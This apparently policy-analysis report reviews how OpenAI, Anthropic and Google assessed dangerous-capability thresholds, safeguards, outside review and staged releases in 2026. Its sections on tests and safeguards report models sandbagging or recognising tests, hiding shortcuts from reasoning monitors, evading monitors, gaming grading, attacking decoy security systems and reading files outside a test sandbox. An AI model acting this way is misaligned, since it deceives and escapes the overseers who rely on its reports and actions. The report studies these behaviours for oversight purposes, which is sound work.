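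METR (June 2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set a limit from the tests alone. It instead used the trend from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the next model will continue the trend.

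A developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can act as though it has. Anthropic does this for known biological and chemical weapons, applying the matching protections to recent models, including misuse filters, access controls and security for the weights. Once those are in place, it may spend less time on whether the model really crossed the threshold. This is sensible and fairly easy, because Anthropic has already built the safeguards. It is much harder when the safeguards don't exist yet, and a company then has a strong reason to find that its model is below the threshold.

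Developers do not always respond to an uncertain test result with precaution. In a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models had apparently reached the top of the test's scale and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but a test that models have maxed out can justify treating a model as dangerous about as well as it justifies calling the result inconclusive, so a framework needs to specify in advance which response applies.

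### OpenAI's assessment of Astra

Astra is the clearest case so far of a developer moving from doubt to a firm finding. OpenAI announced its first conclusion on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated all its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower.

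Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to the model's training and testing, and began preparing safeguards for a Critical release. If the company had waited for certainty, it would have kept using the model under the old controls for more than three weeks.

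During those weeks OpenAI looked for better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score was hard to interpret because the test couldn't measure any ability beyond 100%, and because the flaws were already public and might have been in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 high-severity flaws that researchers had recently disclosed in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It labelled the set June–August 2026. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

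Those two discoveries are stronger evidence than the scores, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and in both it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but its published examples cover only a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. Testing every important system would have taken far too long, so the company had to generalise from a few difficult targets. It drew the more cautious conclusion, against its own commercial interest. The announcement gives no result for the threshold's other condition, on new kinds of attack, but meeting either condition is enough.

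### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic's equivalent test case is its threshold for automated research, which is met if a model replaces the company's researchers or if AI doubles the pace of progress. The company's published position on the threshold changed several times in 2026.

| Date | Occasion | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not crossed, though "increasingly difficult" to rule out |
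| August | Risk Report on models as of 15 July | AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed by this model, with uncertainty |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Met, on the basis of expected future models |

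The February finding rested on little evidence. Models scored too close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests for the tests to distinguish them, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. Staff who use a model every day know a lot about its failings, but 16 is a small sample, and they work for the company whose model is under review.

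By August, Anthropic was directly measuring how much AI accelerated its research. Its public *Risk Report* (2026) said the acceleration was significant, but not yet by a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 "plausible". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

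In the earlier example of ninefold progress a year, an acceleration of 1.97 would multiply effective computing by about 76 in a year (9^1.97), compared with 81 at the threshold (9^2). Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress accurately enough for that difference to mean much. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". Publishing "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2".

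METR also studied acceleration inside Anthropic using extensive non-public data. AP (2026) summarised the finding as AI development running about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is close to the threshold but not identical to it, because Anthropic's policy compares the present pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the published findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Outsiders can't easily settle whether she is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers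 go faster.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases the determination on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz thought was wrong. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading, and the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

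Zinner is right about the logic, and a forecast is the better trigger here, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has doubled, the research that doubled it is over. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November amendment that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But a forecast is also harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. The filing was also an odd place for the news, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

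On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The wording of the filing identifies that part as the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has therefore activated its own plan for that threshold, which does not require it to stop or slow training. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. These goals include recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

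Anthropic had already finished at least one of these projects. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters on 6 October, five weeks before the determination. Crossing the threshold therefore partly confirmed work that was already under way or done. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

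### Too little time

OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer before its release. According to 2025 press reports, the company had since cut testing from months to days for some models. OpenAI defended the shorter testing by citing automation. This defence has some merit, since a computer can run thousands of benchmark questions overnight. But automation helps less when experts must work on difficult targets or staff must first build a test set, and much of the evidence against Astra came from such work.

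The most reliable figures since then come from outside testers of Anthropic's models, so they neither confirm nor refute the reports about OpenAI. METR (September 2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and called its assessment preliminary. METR (November 2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release. That left Anthropic ample time to respond, but if a company keeps training a model after such a test, the released model will differ somewhat from the one tested.

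The most likely effect of time pressure is that testers leave things out. In 2024, Anthropic adopted a six-month interval between tests to avoid rushing them, but new models now arrive every couple of months, so that interval would miss several of them. Anthropic now tests each important model, which avoids that problem but makes the length of a test depend on the launch schedule.

### Models that recognise a test

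A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This matters most for thresholds about misaligned models, where testers want to know how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

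One way to guard against misleading results is to read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of the model cheating on its tasks. OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to establish that the results were not misleading.

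The defence works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use, which is reassuring, though less so given the model's ability to avoid detection.

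### Tests that wear out

New models have outgrown many tests, including ExploitBench. According to a blog post on cybersecurity, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated automated-research risk "low", but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

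Replacing a test is slow, and the replacement may not last. OpenAI's 20 flaws were useful because they were recent, but a model trained on data from late 2026 could have read about all of them. Anthropic's move from task scores to measurements of its own research speed is one way to avoid this problem, since research speed has no maximum score. However, the evidence then becomes confidential and arrives late.

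Some tests were never good measures. Anthropic intends to drop one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that high scores mean a design would work in reality. Dropping a bad test is right, but it means readers can no longer use its scores to compare new models with earlier ones.

### The tested version and the shipped version

The model that testers examine can differ from the one people use. Participants in the biology trials of Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic considered representative. METR's study of acceleration calls the version of Mythos 5.2 it tested "Model 3 Early". OpenAI obtained its published Astra results using the permissions of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for cyber defenders, rather than ordinary customers' settings.

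The less restricted version is the right one to test against a threshold, because the test is meant to show what the model can do if its safeguards fail. The results are a poor guide to how the model behaves for ordinary users. On Anthropic's website, for example, safety instructions attached to each conversation made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better.

The software around a model can also hide what the model can do. Teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercise reported serious practical problems, some caused by the product and its tools rather than the model. Better tools could therefore make the same model more dangerous after release, without any new training that would trigger another round of tests.

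### What outside testers get to see

Outside testers provide a check on this process, within limits the developer sets. METR has published the clearest account of the terms it works under, which vary a good deal from model to model.

| Model | What METR worked from | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | The model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Deliberate underperformance was unlikely |
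| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Remote access and a small amount of information from Anthropic | Probably unable to automate long research projects reliably; no upper limit from tests alone |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days of remote access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Consistent with Anthropic's finding of low risk |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Remote access, a questionnaire and an interview | Well ahead of Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers; unlikely to automate AI research fully |

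For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests of its own, so it was largely checking whether Anthropic had drawn reasonable conclusions from its own data. That may well be the best use of ten days, since nobody outside the company could repeat 212 benchmarks in that time. METR did the work without pay. It drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

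Giving outsiders a powerful model also carries some risk. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment and read files outside it. The company rated the incident low in severity. OpenAI planned to recommend security controls to the organisations testing Astra.

The public learns less about testing by governments. OpenAI promised in August that "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations would test Astra, but named none of them. It reported no findings from them in its 1 September announcement, though it promised more detail in the system card. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic published the results in their own section of the system card, under alignment. Since 2024, when it had a different name, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic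 that provide for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI did not mention the center in either of its Astra announcements.

All of these tests take place before release, which can be late for a model that the company has already been using internally for weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already using internally. It came out of a pilot that the four companies took part in between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

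## Deciding whether the safeguards suffice, and who decides

Once a developer finds that a model has reached a threshold, or cannot rule it out, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. That judgement usually rests on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" for AI, because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes an equally rigorous argument hard to write. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ask their staff for some version of a safety case, but they expect it to establish different things.

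### What the safeguards have to achieve

OpenAI staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report and choose, for each one, a way to measure it and a level it has to reach. To address the risk from malicious users, OpenAI lets staff argue that nobody can get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address the risk from a misaligned model, they can argue that the model couldn't do the harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions or human values, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the permissions it would need. Staff then estimate the remaining risk, and OpenAI decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it.

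OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a pass mark is the level each safeguard has to reach. The company sets these levels separately for each release and has not promised to publish them, so a reader who learns how well a safeguard performed still doesn't know what level was required.

Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" but doesn't specify what evidence to use. For weapons, it also requires its filters to be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI filters that block dangerous exchanges. Outsiders could in principle test whether the filters meet this standard. Anthropic sets no comparable minimum for misaligned models, and it admits that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

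Google wants the remaining risk to be at an "acceptable level". Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which replaced the September 2025 text in April, lists what assessors consider: how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will offer the model, how often related harms have occurred, and what other public models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level, and a lighter assessment at a new, lower tier. Google concedes that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

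Google's test for misuse safeguards also applies only to external release. As long as Google secures the weights, it can train and internally use a model that can provide dangerous information about weapons without meeting that test. OpenAI is stricter here, because it requires adequate safeguards for a model at its Critical level even during development.

The companies also treat benefits differently. Anthropic has to explain whether a model's benefits justify the remaining risk, and Google wants safeguards in proportion to the danger, "balancing safety with innovation". OpenAI does not list benefits among the factors its safety advisers weigh, which makes its wording the strictest of the three. But a company can satisfy any of these standards by judging the results good enough, so it matters a great deal who makes that judgment.

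### Who signs off

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions |
| Anthropic | Staff experts who write the Risk Report, and colleagues who criticise it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if marginal risk plays a major part |
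| Google DeepMind | AGI Futures Council, on long-term risks only | Launch Review forum | The framework names nobody |

OpenAI's chief executive answers for revenue as well as safety. The company's leadership also appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without consulting the group. The group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's words. So if the chief executive wants a release, only the directors can stop it, and only if they hear about the problem in time. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. A chief executive who overrode the group would probably have to explain it to the staff, which is a deterrent because the company's researchers can easily find other jobs.

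The advisers also depend on others for their evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Safeguards also cost money. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced last summer adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The person who decides whether that monitoring is necessary also has to find the computing power for it.

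At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, interprets it and approves decisions on training and deployment. On a natural reading of the policy, either of them can block a release, but it has no procedure for resolving a disagreement and does not protect the officer from dismissal. The chief executive is also responsible for revenue and, since 19 November, has been accountable to public shareholders.

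The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and then relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to that risk. The chief executive and the officer approve the risk assessment that would lead to that conclusion. This is an odd design, because it involves the people with the least commercial responsibility only after those with the most have said the danger is high. In August, Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, but neither went above "low", so the extra approval may not be needed for some time.

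Google's approval process is the hardest to follow. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its current approach, it promised to hold back general release until the "appropriate corporate governance body" had approved the safety case, but it did not name that body. Google DeepMind (2025) later extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) identified a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". The AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, only advises.

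Version 3.1 of Google's framework has a governance section, but a GovAI researcher complained in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that it leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who approve a Gemini model are also responsible for selling it. Google's process may well be more independent than its competitors', but Google gets little credit for this because outsiders can't see the process.

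### Claude Opus 4: protections as a precaution

Anthropic made the first prominent decision of this kind on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls ASL-3 protections. These combine filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed its weapons threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it applied the protections without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

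This was the right response to uncertainty, and Anthropic accepted the drawbacks of the filters before anybody could prove they were necessary. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and Anthropic now excluded attacks by any sophisticated insider. It argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to result from a weakness in the filters than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible for weapons, but a company that changes a standard just before having to meet it will always seem to be weakening it.

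The protections also had a gap that Anthropic missed. The weapons filters did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the company's August Risk Report. Contractors are presumably easier to trace than anonymous members of the public, so the danger was smaller than the figure of 133 million suggests. But Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off for contractors. Everyone who approved the report's original judgement believed this safeguard was fully on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that the company retroactively worsened its rating for known weapons after it found the gap.

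### OpenAI's case for Astra

In its announcement of 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Its argument covered misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in which testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of its previous level. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51).

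Real attempts aren't independent, and refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI also runs filters outside the model, looks for patterns of abuse across conversations, and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. Somebody who tried eight times might lose the account before succeeding. OpenAI also limited who could use Astra for advanced cyber work. The refusal rate therefore understates the overall protection, but OpenAI's conclusion depends on how well all the layers work together, and its announcement included no figure for that.

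OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident to test the model's own behaviour. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

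These results are encouraging but limited. Both models ran without their normal cyber safeguards, so the 56% figure does not measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved for customers. How much a score of zero shows depends on the number of trials, since no attempts in 100 independent tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model may recognise a decoy, especially one based on a well-known incident. OpenAI also added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically, and it warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

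OpenAI's process is harder to defend than its evidence. It used the same announcement to set out what Critical safeguards must do and to judge Astra's good enough. At the time, it was still running a new round of attacks on those safeguards, and it left the fuller results for the system card. The announcement did not mention the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or who accepted the remaining risk.

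### Google's case for Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). On 13 October, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers and published its safety account. Google may have finished its review well before then, but outsiders could not question the published case before the model was in general use.

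Google's extensive *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Argon against the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, with independent external testing in each area, and examines how well the misuse safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. It also assesses at length the risk of losing control of the model and lists the assumptions behind that assessment. On automated research, Google found no significant acceleration of the whole process. AI was taking over some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. A month later, Anthropic reached a very different conclusion about its own research. The two companies may be in different positions or may be measuring different things, and it is hard to tell which from the published evidence.

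*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally penalised a model during training for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it had become more honest. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The result is also a warning about safety cases that depend on monitoring that reasoning, as OpenAI's case for Astra partly does.

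Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. Google disclosed both findings. It is less clear how much they influenced the decision to release the model, because there is no published definition of "acceptable" to compare them with.

### Risk Reports and their reviewers

A developer that approves models one at a time can miss risks that build up across the company. Anthropic therefore publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the more dangerous models it uses internally. In each report, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and list any safeguards that changed or failed since the previous report.

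Anthropic has published two risk reports, in February and August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither label comes with a probability, so it's hard to know how much worse "low" is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he had been sceptical of the exercise but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much alarming information it could have withheld, provided the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

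Outside reviewers are meant to test that condition. Anthropic first piloted such a review in October 2025, when Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR and an internal team reviewed the report. Anthropic gave both all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

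When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it again planned to publish its sabotage report shortly afterward, and METR's review followed in March. METR also examined the automated-research section of the first full Risk Report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that it had five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access was enough for METR to find some weak reasoning. But the review dealt with automated research, so it was unlikely to discover that the weapons filters were off.

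Anthropic's rules for a full outside review are fairly strict. Reviewers must be experts with no financial interest in the company, the trust must approve their selection, and they may publish criticism. The timing is weaker, because reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, then have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already decided. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, which would be a considerable improvement.

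A full review is required only if the trust asks for one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. In November, Anthropic found that it had met that threshold, but it based the finding on future models, not on Mythos 5.2. Read literally, the rule might not require a review of the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, if that report covers only present models. However, Anthropic promises outside review in its separate list of plans for the threshold, and it has already let METR read passages that it removed from the February report. Anthropic will probably arrange a review anyway, but it should correct the rule's wording.

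### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer mostly sees what the company chose to write down. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within the company with access similar to an employee's, and so can look for things nobody thought to put in a report. Anthropic's chief executive proposed the idea for the whole industry in autumn 2026 and committed his own company to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. By then, a White House accord had also urged other developers to take similar steps.

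It is too early to judge the results. Embedded evaluators could have noticed the contractor gap by checking the systems themselves, which readers of a Risk Report could not do. But Amodei describes their access, not a power to stop anything. Their influence will depend on whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission and whether they arrive before a release decision.

### The objection that developers mark their own work

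The obvious objection is that the developer chooses the tests, writes the argument, sets the pass mark and grades the result, and then earns money if the model passes. Even honest staff can get this wrong if they give themselves the benefit of the doubt in a series of close decisions.

Developers also control what outsiders can learn about their safety reviews. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents, US Rep. Casar asked the company for more information. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions he considers unanswered, including which models and what period the review covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents.

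Developers reply, in part, that only the company has the unreleased model, the training records and the staff who understand them, and that an outsider would need months to catch up. Amodei adds that publishing risk analyses helps the public oversee companies, and that good practices spread because recruits and customers reward companies for adopting them. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel reports Anthropic had introduced. Risk Reports have been slower to spread, and the GovAI researcher listed their absence among the gaps in Google's framework.

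Amodei also argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Even if he is sincere, the objection still applies, because he is one of the two people who would have to reach that conclusion, and doing so would threaten Anthropic's income.

The reply is strongest on disclosure. Anthropic revealed a failure in its own filters, OpenAI gave its model the worst available rating, and METR has publicly disagreed with a company that gave it confidential material. Self-assessment this open is much better than self-assessment in private. But openness has little effect on the decision itself, because none of the outside reviewers or evaluators described here can block a release.

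## Releasing a model in stages

After approving a release, a developer still has to decide who gets access first, which abilities to switch off for which users, what evidence it needs before widening access, and what would make it reverse that step. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI settled the first two questions in detail but were much vaguer about the other two, which makes it hard to hold them to a plan.

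### Who gets what, and when

Both companies now give cyber defenders access first. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so they aim to let the people who maintain important software fix its flaws before attackers get a comparable model. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" and warns that the advantage may be temporary.

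A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also give different users different abilities. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used different sets of filters on one underlying model. Cyber defenders got a version without the cybersecurity filters. Selected biologists were to get a version without the biology and chemistry filters that kept the cybersecurity filters. Everyone else got a version with all the filters. This is better than a single list of trusted users, because biologists don't need help breaking into computers any more than anyone else does.

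Both companies gave a sensible aim for moving to the next stage, but neither set a measurable condition, so each decides for itself when it has met its aim. Anthropic had said it would release such a model generally once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would widen access to Astra's cyber abilities once it was confident the model had "the right calibration".

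The evidence for a wider release can also be mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private firms tried to get past Astra's safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet the agreed criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some, which it then addressed. But Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI called this decline in monitorability serious but released the model anyway, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That may have been reasonable, since Astra broke fewer safety restrictions in other tests. But OpenAI had not said beforehand how much harder a model could become to monitor before it would delay the release.

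Developers can most easily reverse a stage one account at a time. For a single account, OpenAI can add monitoring, make the model refuse more requests, cut off its advanced biology or cyber abilities, or ban the user. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether soon after their launch, on the US government's orders, and later restored them. In their launch announcements, neither company said how much misuse would lead it to withdraw a model on its own initiative.

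### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has long defended releasing successive models and learning from each one, a policy it calls iterative deployment. It argues that developers cannot foresee in a laboratory all the ways people will use or misuse a model, so they need contact with real users. It also argues that schools, courts and security teams can adapt more easily to a series of moderate steps than to one huge step prepared in secret.

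Experience in 2026 gives this argument some support. OpenAI used Astra internally before releasing it, at first under tighter restrictions. It based its monitoring of customers' use on the system it had developed for its own staff. Anthropic learned from its first outside users that the slow part of securing software was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Testing the model alone could not have shown this. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new kinds of attack and partly to find harmless requests that its filters wrongly block.

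The objection to releasing models in stages is that rivals also learn from each release. It shows them what is possible and puts pressure on them to respond. They can also train their own models on the released model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic built a filter against this into Fable 5. Each release can therefore speed up the arrival of the next, more dangerous model that society is supposed to be preparing for.

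It is harder to show that a particular release made a rival hurry. OpenAI was offering a restricted model called GPT-5.5-Cyber by 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced its own (Çelebi, 2026, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*). OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 from scratch in that time, though it may have hurried the specialised version or its launch. In the week of Astra's release, Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models, but companies plan such launches well ahead.

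As a release widens, the developer's learning and the spread of the model's capabilities grow at different rates. Releasing a model to fifty security teams can teach its developer a great deal about its cyber abilities while giving competitors few of its answers to copy. The case for iterative deployment therefore supports small early stages more than a quick move to general release.

### Claude Mythos: from February to June

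Claude Mythos is the most complete example of a staged release so far. Anthropic had its first models of this class in February 2026, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The public learned of the model in March through a data leak. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year.

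*Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners. Google also took part. Around 40 other organisations that maintain critical software could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits.

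*Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

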